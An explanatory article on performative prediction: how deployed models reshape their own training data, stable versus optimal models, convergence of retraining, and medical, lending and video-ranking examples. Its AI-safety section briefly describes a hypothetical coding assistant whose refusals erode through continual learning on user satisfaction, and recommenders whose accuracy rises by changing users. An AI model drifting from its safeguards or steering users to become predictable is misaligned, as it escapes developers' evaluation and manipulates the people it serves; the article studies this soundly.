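# How an AI system's deployed actions shift the data it learns from

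## How a deployed model changes its own future training data

A machine-learning model is a program whose settings, called parameters, are fitted to past data. Once its developers deploy it, people and other programs act on its outputs. For example, a bank sets an interest rate, or an app puts one video ahead of another. Those actions affect what happens next, and records of the results become training data for the following version. The names researchers now use for this loop date from 2020. Their main question is whether repeated retraining eventually produces a stable model, or whether each new version keeps changing the data that the next one has to fit.

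Short-video platforms run a simple version of the loop. Their feeds start each video automatically, so clicks are a weak sign of interest, and the platforms rely instead on watch time, the number of seconds a viewer stays with a video. *Beyond a Scalar* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how platforms log watch time for nearly every video they show and how predicted watch time directly shapes which videos get exposure.

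In a hypothetical example, a small trial places a new series of cooking videos deep in the feed. Viewers stay for 10 seconds on average, so the first model predicts 10. Based on that prediction, the ranking system moves the videos nearer the start of a session, where people have more patience, and the average rises to 15 seconds. Engineers retrain on the new log, and the second model predicts 15. The videos move up again, and viewers now stay for 17.5 seconds. After another retraining, the third model predicts 17.5, and the average reaches 18.75. This can happen without any change in viewers' tastes. Each model fits its training data exactly, but deploying it changes where the videos appear, which makes its prediction too low.

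These figures follow the rule z = 10 + 0.5θ, where θ is the prediction that the platform deploys and z is the average watch time that results. The general form is z = a + bθ, where a is the outcome under a prediction of zero and b is the change in the outcome for each unit increase in the prediction. If b = 0, the prediction has no effect on the outcome, as with a private guess about tomorrow's rain. A positive b makes predictions partly self-fulfilling, and a negative b makes them partly self-defeating. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives traffic as an example of the negative case. A service that predicts light traffic on a road draws drivers onto it.

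### Three channels from the model to the data

A deployed model can change its future training data through three channels: arrival (who turns up), behaviour (how those people behave) and recording (which outcomes get recorded). These condense the five feedback loops in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, where Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) checked their scheme against 24 earlier papers.

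A deployed model can change who supplies its future training data. Pagan and colleagues describe how voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa understand native speakers better than non-native ones. Some non-native speakers stop using the product, so a larger share of the company's new recordings comes from native speakers, and the next version understands non-native speakers even less well. The company may have trouble noticing, because the people whose speech would reveal the problem are no longer in its data, and its measured accuracy can even rise. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) makes a similar point about a news outlet whose inflammatory stories attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate ones away. Losing the moderates can make the outlet's recommendations look better in its figures.

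The behaviour channel covers people who stay in the population but act differently. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. News recommendations can shift a reader's opinion on a political issue, which affects what they want to read later. A system can also change a measurement without changing the person. Pagan and colleagues give the example of viewing time, which depends on what the system offered earlier, even if those offers didn't affect anyone's interests.

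A deployed model can shift its future training data without changing the people it acts on, because its decisions affect which outcomes get recorded. A lender finds out whether an applicant repays only after granting the loan, an employer sees the skills only of the people it hired, and predictive policing systems register crime only in the neighbourhoods that officers patrol. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the same effect in recommenders, where users give feedback only on the items that the system recommended. The effect is uneven on short-video platforms, where a few popular videos get much of the exposure and most get too little, according to *Generate the browsing process for short-video recommendation* (2025).

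Suppose the first model for the cooking videos had predicted 2 seconds rather than 10. The ranking system would rarely have shown them. The few viewers who found them would have stayed for 11 seconds, but the engineers would have received hardly any such records. Ranking collects more data on videos the model overrates than on those it underrates, so underestimates tend to survive. Video length also skews the log, because longer videos leave room for longer watch times. *Hierarchical Exponential-Gaussian Mixtures for Watch-Time Distribution Prediction* (2026) warns that models trained on the raw seconds may over-favour longer videos.

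Statisticians have older names for two of these effects. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the distribution of features x across cases, while the relation between features and outcomes stays the same. Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the probability of each outcome y for a case with features x. Krueger and colleagues match covariate shift with a changing user base and concept shift with a given user's changing interests, which correspond roughly to arrival and behaviour.

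*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives hospital examples of both shifts. A triage system may change which patients arrive without changing how symptoms relate to illness, which is a covariate shift. A model that flags patients at high risk of readmission may trigger follow-up care that keeps them out of hospital, so the same features no longer predict the same outcome, which is a concept shift. Old records remain sound evidence after a pure covariate shift but become misleading after a concept shift. The recording channel can produce data that looks like either one. If a bank lends strictly by the features in its data, its loan book shows a skewed mix of applicants but a correct relation between features and repayment. If loan officers also follow hunches that never enter the data, the recorded relation becomes inaccurate too.

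### Self-induced shift and external drift

Some of the change in any stream of data is external drift, which would have happened whichever model the developers had deployed. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a crash-prediction system that is trained on summer driving and is then used in snow, and Fybish and Susnjak give the example of an ageing population. Self-induced shift is the change that the deployed model's own outputs or actions cause.

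A change caused by the model's ranking can look identical in a log to a change in users' interests. If the average watch time for cooking videos rises from 10 to 15 seconds, the cause may be their higher position or a sudden fashion for home cooking, and retraining responds to both in the same way. After retraining, a fashion runs its course regardless of the new model, but a rise caused by the ranking leads to a further rise once the new model moves the videos up again.

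Self-induced shift can be desirable. Krueger and colleagues describe a system that alerts drivers to imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake and the predicted collisions do not happen, so the system makes its own predictions false, as its designers intended. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) discuss a similar example in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Some school districts in the United States predict which students may fail to graduate, then spend more on those students in the hope of proving the predictions wrong.

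Even a welcome shift complicates retraining. After a year of successful alerts, the log contains few crashes in the situations that used to be most dangerous. A new version trained on that log, without any record of the alerts, would rate those situations as safe and stop warning about them.

Krueger and colleagues introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first circulated in 2020) introduced the term "performative prediction." Kehrenberg and colleagues trace the word "performative" to the philosophy of language, where it applies to sentences such as "I apologize," which perform an act rather than describe something.

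Economists worried that forecasts could change outcomes long before machine learning. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that statistics and economic theory alone could never forecast the economy, because an authoritative forecast would set off activity that changed the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace the formal reply to 1954, when Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that if a bounded outcome responds continuously to the published forecast, at least one possible forecast will still come true after publication.

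### The distribution map and the retraining loop

Perdomo and colleagues replaced the fixed data of textbook machine learning with a distribution map, a rule that gives the distribution of data (the possible cases and outcomes, with their frequencies) that would arise if developers deployed a given model. In retraining, the developers repeatedly deploy the current model, collect the data that follow, and fit a new model to those data to replace it.

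In symbols, let θ stand for the model's parameters, z for one data point, and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss, a number that measures how badly model θ does on z. The distribution map sends θ to a distribution D(θ). Starting from some model θ₀, exact retraining computes

θₜ₊₁ = G(θₜ) = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

E stands for the average, and "argmin" picks the model that minimizes it, so the new model has the lowest average loss on the data its predecessor produced. Perdomo and colleagues call this procedure repeated risk minimization. The problem is that the new model is fit to data from D(θₜ) but will face data from D(θₜ₊₁). In the cooking example, θ is a single number and D(θ) is the spread of watch times around 10 + 0.5θ. Under squared error, the best single prediction is the average, so G(θ) = 10 + 0.5θ.

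The formalism keeps D fixed, so it can't represent external drift. It also ignores past deployments, so deploying the same model a second time gives the same data. It assumes that people have finished responding before the developers collect their data. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that traffic will probably settle within hours of new route recommendations, while lenders may wait years for applicants to adapt to a new credit model. And because D depends on the model's exact parameters, the formalism allows people to react to numbers that most companies keep private, although real users mostly react to the outputs they see.

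### Loss, curvature and contraction

Whether the loop of deployment and retraining settles depends on how much a change in the model shifts the data, and how much a change in the data shifts the retrained model.

For the cooking videos, let the loss be half the squared error, ½(z − θ)². Loss can be pictured as height, where each location is a possible model and training is a search for the lowest point. A strongly convex loss is shaped like a bowl that curves upward everywhere by at least some positive amount γ (gamma), so it has a single lowest point, and tilting the bowl slightly moves that point only slightly. If the bottom were nearly flat, the same tilt could move the lowest point to the far side.

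If the loss is β-smooth, moving a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss at any given model by at most β, so a small change in the data changes the slope only slightly. Perdomo and colleagues assume the same limit when the model changes and the data stay fixed.

The earth mover's distance, or Wasserstein-1 distance, measures how far the data have moved. If each distribution is a heap of sand, the distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved times how far it travels. If every viewer watches 5 seconds longer, the distance is 5. Sensitivity, ε (epsilon), is the most that the data distribution can move per unit of change in the model's parameters. If a 10-second difference in the deployed prediction moves every viewer's watch time by 5 seconds, ε is 0.5.

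Now change the deployed model by one unit. The data move by at most ε, the slope of the loss changes by at most εβ, and the bottom of the bowl moves by at most εβ/γ. Perdomo and colleagues prove accordingly that

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖

for any two models θ and θ′, where the double bars denote distance. The ratio ρ = εβ/γ is the feedback strength. When it is below 1, retraining is a contraction: it brings any two models closer together, like a photocopier on a reduction setting, whose copies of copies shrink towards a dot. Half the squared error has β = γ = 1, so the cooking example has ρ = 0.5. A prediction of 20 seconds would reproduce itself there (10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20), which makes it a stable point, a model that retraining returns unchanged. The successive models at 10, 15 and 17.5 lie 10, 5 and 2.5 seconds away from it.

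### Between supervised and reinforcement learning

Ordinary supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict outcomes from examples, assumes that the examples come from one fixed distribution, so more data give a more accurate estimate of it. Research on concept drift had already dropped that assumption and allowed the distribution to change for any reason. Perdomo and colleagues credit this research with recognizing the importance of retraining, but say it did not analyse where retraining leads in the long run. Their own framework covers only the changes that the model causes, and this narrower scope allows definite answers to that question.

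In reinforcement learning, a policy is meant to change its surroundings, as a chess program must change the board to win. Training rewards the policy for actions that lead to good states. Kehrenberg and colleagues recast the retraining loop in these terms, with the deployment of a model as the action and its average loss as the score. Exact retraining does not use this framing. It fits each model to the latest batch of data as given, so training does not reward the watch-time model for having made viewers easier to predict. The model still influences viewers, however, and Krueger and colleagues point out that a recommender's accuracy can rise because its predictions improved or because its users changed.

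Each deployment also gives the platform more information than a reward alone would. The platform sees the full distribution of watch times, so its engineers can calculate how any other model would have scored on the same records. However, they cannot calculate from those records how that model would have scored on the data its own deployment would have produced.

### Why the loop matters for AI safety

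Developers cannot foresee every situation that an AI system will meet, and a system that behaved well in training may generalize badly and do something unintended in a new one. One proposed remedy is to keep training during deployment, so that each bad decision becomes an example to correct. That works if single mistakes do little harm and corrections arrive faster than the system changes its own circumstances. At present, systems mostly learn from deployment one release at a time. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how developers of large language models freeze the parameters, collect feedback, and later fine-tune and deploy a new version. Models that kept learning while in use would speed up both the corrections and the shift, and *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (Chan, 2026)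 lists auto-induced shift among the problems that such learning makes worse. The Oxford Martin paper gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that updates on whatever satisfies its users. Most users who object to a refusal have legitimate reasons, so over thousands of exchanges the assistant comes to refuse less often, even though no one has attacked it.

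## What it means for retraining to settle: stable models and optimal models

In the cooking-video example, retraining moves the prediction toward 20 seconds, where it stops changing. If a higher position adds the same number of seconds to every viewer's watch time, 20 is also the most accurate prediction the platform could deploy. In general, though, retraining can settle on a model even when another would have a lower loss once deployed.

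Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average loss of model θ on the data that arise when developers deploy model φ. A stable point θₛ satisfies

Risk(θₛ, D(θₛ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θₛ)) for every model θ,

and an optimal point θₒ satisfies

Risk(θₒ, D(θₒ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every model θ.

A stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that its own deployment produces. Perdomo and colleagues call a model's loss on its own data, Risk(θ, D(θ)), its performative risk. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk of any model, where each model's loss is measured on the data it would produce if deployed.

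### A coin whose bias depends on the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with biased coins. Each coin has a visible label X, either +1 or −1. The model forecasts a ½ + θX chance of heads, and the true chance is ½ + μX + εθX. Here μ is the coin's bias apart from any forecast, and ε is how strongly the forecast shifts the true chance. We set both to 0.2 and score the forecasts by squared error.

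When no forecast influences the coins, those with label +1 land heads 70% of the time, so the best fit is θ = 0.20. Deploying that model raises the chance of heads to 74%, which makes its forecast of 70% too low. Repeated retraining moves θ to 0.24, then 0.248, and it settles at μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the forecast and the actual frequency are both 75%.

The optimal model is μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.333. It forecasts 83.3% for coins that then land heads 76.7% of the time. Its forecasts are wrong, but it has a lower loss than the stable model because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. If the chance of heads is p, the average squared error is p(1 − p), which is the coin's own randomness, plus the square of the gap between the forecast and p. This comes to 0.1875 + 0 for the stable model and 0.1789 + 0.0044, or about 0.183, for the optimal model.

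| Model that produced the data | Loss of model 0.20 | Loss of model 0.25 | Loss of model 0.333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.1940 | 0.1925 | 0.2011 |
| 0.25 | 0.1900 | 0.1875 | 0.1944 |
| 0.333 | 0.1833 | 0.1792 | 0.1833 |

The stable model has the lowest loss in its own row, and the optimal model has the lowest loss on the diagonal, where each model is tested on the data it produces. In the bottom row, which shows the optimal model's data, the model 0.25 has a lower loss than the optimal model. Engineers who deployed the optimal model and then retrained would switch to 0.267, which fits that data best, with a loss of 0.179. Once they deployed 0.267, its loss would be 0.186, higher than the loss before they retrained. Neither model here is both stable and optimal, and Kehrenberg and colleagues note that neither property implies the other in general.

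Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a model's performative risk into learning, which is how well the model fits the current data, and steering, which is the change in its loss when its deployment shifts the data. Going from 0.25 to 0.333 worsens the fit to current data by 0.007, but steering lowers the loss by 0.011. In the cooking example, steering brings no such gain as long as the position changes only the average watch time and not its spread. Under z = a + bθ, the stable and optimal predictions are then both a/(1 − b), for any b other than 1.

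### Why developers can check stability but not optimality

To check whether a deployed model is stable, developers collect data while it is running, fit the best model they can to those data, and see whether the new model does any better on them. If it doesn't, the deployed model is stable. This check needs only the deployed model's row of the table, which is the row they have data for.

Checking that a model is optimal requires the whole diagonal, which gives each model's loss on the data its own deployment produces. To developers who have deployed only the 0.25 model, the 0.333 model looks worse, because its loss on their records is 0.194. Its loss would be 0.183 if they deployed it, but they have no flips from that deployment. To check optimality, they would have to deploy every candidate or know the distribution map well enough to calculate the data each would produce.

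Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because developers at a stable point see no data that count against their model, just as people in an echo chamber hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic introduced the comparison in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) and used it to argue that developers should minimize performative risk directly instead of retraining until the model stops changing.

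### How far apart the two can be

Perdomo and colleagues prove that every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal point. Here ε is the sensitivity, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and L is the most the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The theorem holds when all three limits exist and γ is above zero. It does not require retraining to converge, which takes further conditions.

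The proof compares the two models on the stable model's data. Let d be the distance between them. The stable model minimizes the loss on this data, and the loss is strongly convex with parameter γ, so the optimal model's loss is higher by at least γd²/2. But on the optimal model's own data, its loss is no higher than the stable model's loss on the stable model's data. The optimal model's loss must therefore be at least γd²/2 higher on the stable model's data than on its own. The two sets of data are at most εd apart, so this difference is at most Lεd. Combining the two bounds gives d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

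For the coin, with θ anywhere from 0 to 1, L and γ are both 2, so the bound is 0.4, while the actual distance is 0.083. Under squared error, L grows with the largest possible error, so the theorem gives no bound when outcomes can be arbitrarily large.

Miller and colleagues construct a case where the bound is useless and the stable point is the worst model available. It can be read as a bet in which a gambler stakes θ, receives z for each unit staked, and pays a cost of θ²/2, so the loss is θ²/2 − θz. The payout rate depends on the stake, with z = 0.75θ. Staking 1 brings a payout of 0.75 per unit. A gambler who takes that rate as fixed will next stake 0.75, which lowers the rate to 0.5625, and repeating this shrinks the stake toward zero. But a stake of θ earns a net 0.25θ², so any other stake would be better than zero. If stakes must lie between −10 and 10, the best ones earn 25, while retraining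 leads to zero. The bound allows a distance of 15, which is further than any permitted stake lies from zero.

Minimizing performative risk directly has its own difficulty. Perdomo and colleagues show that performative risk can be concave, shaped like a hump instead of a bowl, even when the loss itself is smooth and strongly convex and the feedback strength is below 1. In the coin example it equals

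¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which curves downward once ε exceeds ½. With ε = 0.6 and μ = −0.12, the hump peaks at θ = 0.6. A developer who starts at 0.7 and keeps making small improvements ends at the edge of the range, θ = 1, with a loss of 0.29. The lowest loss, 0.25, is at the opposite edge. (Ordinary retraining happens to find it in this case.)

Miller and colleagues prove that such humps cannot occur if the feedback strength is below ½ and a blend of two models produces data no harder to predict than a mixture of the data the two models produce separately. In some cases, such as the cooking example with a constant spread, performative risk is bowl-shaped at any feedback strength.

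### Accurate forecasts that cause bad outcomes

A bank's forecast of default may come true only because the bank then raised the interest rate. In an extreme version, an applicant with a forecast of p defaults with probability exactly p. If the bank forecasts 0%, it offers a low rate and the applicant repays. If it forecasts 100%, it charges a rate that nobody could pay, and the applicant defaults. Both forecasts always come true, and both are stable and optimal, even though the 100% forecast leads to the applicant's ruin.

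A forecast of 50% would also be correct, since half of those applicants would default, and retraining would not change it. Yet it has the highest squared error of any forecast in this example. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that developers can always find, with a reasonable amount of data and computing, a forecasting rule that stays calibrated after publication, even if outcomes jump abruptly in response to forecasts. The rule may have to pick some forecasts at random. Calibrated means that 30% of the people with a forecast of 30% go on to default, and likewise for every other figure. But Perdomo also proves that a perfectly calibrated rule can explain none of the variation in outcomes and have the highest possible performative risk. The paper adds that developers may choose a loss that measures the outcome itself, such as the number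 of defaults, instead of the forecasting error.

In medicine the same problem can lead to deaths. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital's model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and doctors now treat only patients with a good forecast. Fast-growing tumours have a worse forecast but respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would help.

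As an invented example, suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with radiotherapy and 20% without it. Overall survival falls from 50% to 40% when the hospital adopts the model. Hospitals often judge such models by the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, counting ties as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the deaths caused by the policy widen the survival gap between the two groups.

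A higher AUC can also result from a policy that helps patients. If the hospital had previously treated nobody, treating the patients with the better forecast could widen the same gap by saving some of them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which direction of change in AUC indicates harm, but only for a simple setting in which one yes-or-no feature divides the patients and doctors had earlier treated everyone or no one. In their simulations, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. Doctors do use prognostic scores in small cell lung cancer, as in the example, to avoid aggressive treatment of patients whose outlook is poor.

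A loss of calibration after deployment can warn that a model has changed outcomes, for better or worse. In the radiotherapy example, the model forecast 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived after deployment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has had no effect on outcomes. Retraining removes the warning. The new version forecasts 20%, doctors go on withholding radiotherapy, and 20% survive. Retraining has then reached a stable point, and the model is well calibrated, but the survival rate is lower than it was before deployment.

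Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, follow a similar loop through one round of retraining. In their example, a hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. The model gives a 9% chance to patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. These patients go without ECMO and die, so the retrained model puts the chance for such patients at 0%. If ECMO improved in the meantime, the hospital would have no records of such patients on the newer machines. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced, and looking for patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. Discounting data this way leaves the model less to learn from.

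Both medical teams recommend randomized trials in which some doctors or hospital units use the model and others don't, so that researchers can compare patient outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues caution that such trials can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.

### What minimizing performative risk does to the population

Developers who minimize performative risk rather than only retrain may affect people more strongly, because the model's influence on outcomes becomes part of what they optimize. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) compares this approach with ordinary fitting for yes-or-no outcomes. Minimizing performative risk can select more biased forecasts, push the average outcome towards an extreme, or both. This happens when outcomes move towards the forecast, and also when they move away from it if the effect is strong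 and developers update the model rapidly.

The coin example shows why, if heads stands for default and the labels mark two groups of borrowers. On untouched data, 70% of the riskier group and 30% of the safer group default. The stable model moves these rates to 75% and 25%. The optimal model moves them to 76.7% and 23.3%, while forecasting 83.3% and 16.7%. The lender lowers its loss by exaggerating the difference between the groups, which leads to more defaults in the riskier group.

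Minimizing performative risk can also keep an outcome low. Suppose that half the viewers of the cooking videos always leave after 10 seconds, and the other half stay for 10 + θ seconds when the platform predicts θ. The average is still 10 + 0.5θ, so retraining still leads to a prediction of 20 seconds. At that prediction, half the viewers watch for 10 seconds and half for 30, and the loss (half the squared error) averages 50. If the platform predicts 10 instead, the videos stay low in the feed, the two groups watch for 10 and 20 seconds, and the average loss is 25, the lowest possible. The optimal model would keep predicting 10 seconds for videos that people watch for 15 on average, because placing the videos higher would make watch times harder to predict.

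## When retraining converges, oscillates or runs away

A stable point helps developers only if retraining leads to it. With squared error and the rule z = a + bθ, each round of retraining replaces θ with a + bθ, which multiplies the difference between θ and the stable point by b. The feedback strength ρ is the absolute value of b. The table shows six versions of the loop, all with a = 1 and starting from θ = 0.

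| b | Successive models | Stable point | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75 | 2 | approaches from one side |
| −0.5 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75 | 0.667 | overshoots, by less each time |
| −1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | alternates forever |
| −1.2 | 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.488 | 0.455 | swings grow |
| 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | none | climbs by 1 each round |
| 1.2 | 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64 | −5 | runs away |

As an example of growing swings, suppose θ is a navigation service's forecast of the delay on a road, in minutes above or below usual. When the service forecasts one extra minute, so many drivers take other roads that the delay drops to 0.2 minutes below usual. The next version forecasts −0.2, so drivers return and the delay rises to 1.24 minutes above usual.

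With b = 1.2 there is a stable point at −5, but each round of retraining moves the model further from it, with the distance growing from 5 to 6, then 7.2, then 8.64. A model that started at exactly −5 would stay there, but one that started at −5.1 would fall without limit.

Real quantities have limits. For example, nobody can watch a video for longer than it lasts. Perdomo and colleagues prove that at least one stable point exists when the parameters have fixed limits, the loss is convex and continuous, and the sensitivity is finite. But retraining may not reach a stable point, or may reach one that predicts badly. If θ must lie between −10 and 10, the runaway model climbs to 10 and stays there, predicting 10 for an outcome of 13. The swinging model eventually alternates between −10 and 10, even though 0.455 is still a stable point.

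### The convergence theorem

For losses that are strongly convex and smooth, Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ρ is below 1, exactly one stable point exists and retraining approaches it from any starting model. The proof rests on contraction: if two models lie a distance d apart, retraining on the data that each produces gives two new models at most ρd apart. The shift in the data pushes the new models apart, and the curvature of the loss limits how far. (The same bound holds when a model sits at a limit of its range.)

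If ρ is below 1, each change of model is at most ρ times as large as the one before, so the changes add up to a finite distance. In the cooking example, the first retraining moved the prediction by 5 seconds and ρ was 0.5, so the total movement could not exceed 5/(1 − 0.5) = 10 seconds, which is how far the prediction moves. There can't be two stable points, because retraining would have to leave both in place while also bringing them closer together.

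After t rounds, the remaining distance is at most ρᵗ times the original distance. Cutting it by a factor K takes at most about ln(K)/(1 − ρ) rounds, where ln is the natural logarithm. A thousandfold cut therefore takes at most about 14 rounds at ρ = 0.5 and 138 at ρ = 0.95. The exact counts for z = a + bθ are 10 and 135. Farina and Perdomo (2026) remark in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large social media platform may be able to deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. At three dozen a year, 138 rounds would take nearly four years, and external drift would probably have moved the stable point by then.

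Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024) show in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that no better proof could improve this rate for retraining on the latest data alone, but that reusing older data can.

Developers also have only a sample of the data, which weakens the guarantee. For this case, Perdomo and colleagues require ρ to be below 0.5, and they prove only that the models come within a chosen distance of the stable point and stay there. The number of records needed per round grows steeply with the number of measurements in each record. With 10 measurements, halving the chosen distance takes about 1,000 times as much data.

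Data that the model can't influence make convergence easier. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), the factor by which each retraining multiplies the distance between two models falls in proportion to the share of such data. If a quarter of the records come from people who never see the predictions, a factor of 1.2 becomes 0.9, which is small enough for retraining to converge.

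### What happens when an assumption fails

Retraining may still converge when the feedback strength is above 1, but convergence is no longer guaranteed. Sensitivity measures the steepest response anywhere, and the models' predictions may never come near the range where the response is that steep. Suppose the outcome is 10 for every prediction up to 30, then rises by 1.2 for each unit the prediction increases above 30. Here ρ is 1.2, yet retraining from any starting prediction below 130 ends at 10.

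Perdomo and colleagues show that even very weak feedback can keep retraining from settling if the loss has the wrong shape. One of their counterexamples uses a loss with no curvature, which a trading program can illustrate. The program can hold any position θ from −1 (one share sold short) to 1 (one share owned). Buying a share pushes the price up briefly, after which it falls back by a cent. The program's loss is θz, where z = 0.01θ is the fall in the price. After the program has owned a share, its data contain a falling price, so retraining moves it to the opposite extreme, −1. The price then rises, and retraining moves the program back to 1. This alternation continues forever, however small the effect on the price, because a straight-line loss is lowest at one end of the range or the other, and even a tiny slope is enough to determine which.

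In another counterexample, the loss is strongly convex but its slope jumps at a corner. The loss pulls θ towards 1 but adds a heavy penalty unless θ times the outcome is −1 or lower, and the outcome is 0.1 times the deployed θ. Deploying θ = 2 produces an outcome of 0.2, so retraining moves θ to −5, the value closest to 1 that avoids the penalty. Deploying −5 produces an outcome of −0.5, and retraining moves θ back to 2. If the outcome is only 0.01 times the deployed θ, retraining alternates between 2 and −50, so weaker feedback makes the swings wider.

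Perdomo and colleagues also simulated loan applicants who change two of their features to look more creditworthy. They used real credit records, but the applicants' responses followed an assumed formula. Retraining settled near the optimal point when applicants responded weakly to changes in the model, and oscillated when they responded strongly.

### Decisions made by cutoff

Retraining can also fail because no stable point exists. Suppose a school predicts the chance θ that its students will drop out. If θ is above ½, the school tutors them all and they all graduate (z = 0). Otherwise it does nothing and they all drop out (z = 1).

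If the first model predicts a dropout risk of 0, nobody gets tutoring and everyone drops out. The second model, fitted to that year, predicts 1, so everyone gets tutoring and graduates. The third predicts 0 again, and the cycle repeats. No prediction can come true, because the outcome is always 0 or 1 and predicting either one produces the other. The forecasters of the 1950s could prove that some published forecast would come true because they assumed that outcomes change continuously with the forecast, but here the outcome jumps between 0 and 1.

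Sensitivity is infinite in this example. Predictions of 0.5 and 0.5001 lead to outcomes that differ by 1, so ε would have to be at least 10,000, and closer pairs of predictions raise that minimum without limit. There is still an optimal point at exactly 0.5, where the squared error is 0.25 and every student drops out. A prediction of 0.51 has a slightly higher squared error of 0.26, but every student graduates.

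Cutoffs like this are common because many decisions are yes-or-no while predictions are numbers. A doctor, for example, often treats a patient when the predicted risk passes a fixed level. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cite data from Wisconsin public schools, where students with a low predicted chance of graduating receive extra help and the actual chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff. They call the usual assumption of weak, smooth influence "patently false in practice."

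That judgement fits a single student better than a whole school. A student's outcome changes abruptly when their prediction crosses the line. But if 1,000 students have predictions spread evenly between 0 and 1, raising every prediction by 0.01 moves only 10 across the line. The school's data then change gradually, and the earth mover's distance stays in proportion to the change in the model. The jump is worst when the model gives many people the same score, or when one prediction determines everyone's outcome, as with a forecast for a whole road or market.

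### Finding stable points when feedback is strong

When retraining doesn't reach a stable point, developers may still find one another way. With a = 1 and b = 1.2, they could deploy 0 and 1, observe outcomes of 1 and 2.2, draw a line through those two results and solve for the point where the outcome equals the deployed value, which is −5. The same method works for models with many parameters, as long as the response is linear and the parameters have no limits. With limits, developers must also work out whether each parameter ends at its lower limit, at its upper limit or in between. For 100 parameters, there are 3¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

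Probably no method can avoid such a search in every case, because *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a stable point becomes PPAD-hard just above ρ = 1. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, but for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. Its defining problem, which *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) also uses, involves a network of trails too large to write down. Two small programs give the next and previous points on any trail, and the task is to start from one dead end and find another. Following the trail works but may take exponentially many steps.

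A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD. One such problem is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game such that no player gains by changing only their own. Computer scientists have looked for a fast method for decades without finding one. As further evidence that PPAD is hard, *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) cites several results that tie its difficulty to problems cryptographers believe are hard, such as solving large systems of equations that contain small random errors.

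Anagnostides and colleagues find hard cases even with squared error, a linear response and parameters that each lie between 0 and 1. They count a model as approximately stable if, on the data it produces, no other model's loss is lower by more than some tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.001, hard cases occur with ρ no higher than about 1.07, and a smaller tolerance brings that figure closer to 1.

Their proof disguises a known hard problem as a retraining problem. Take a rule T that turns each model into another, and suppose it is hard to find a fixed point of T, a model that T leaves unchanged. Now imagine a population whose response to model θ is

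z = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ),

where λ is a small positive number. Under squared error the best fit to this data is z itself, so retraining moves the model a fraction λ of the way from θ to T(θ). The model stops moving only where T(θ) = θ, so anyone who could find the stable point would also have found the fixed point of T.

Mixing in so much of θ brings the feedback strength ρ close to 1. If T can stretch distances by at most a factor of 5 and λ is 0.01, then ρ is at most 0.99 + 0.05 = 1.04. The mixing also shrinks each retraining step, so a step of 0.001 now corresponds to a gap of 0.1 between θ and T(θ). Hard cases closer to ρ = 1 therefore require a smaller tolerance. The proof for straight-line responses applies the same scaling to a related problem that was already known to be hard.

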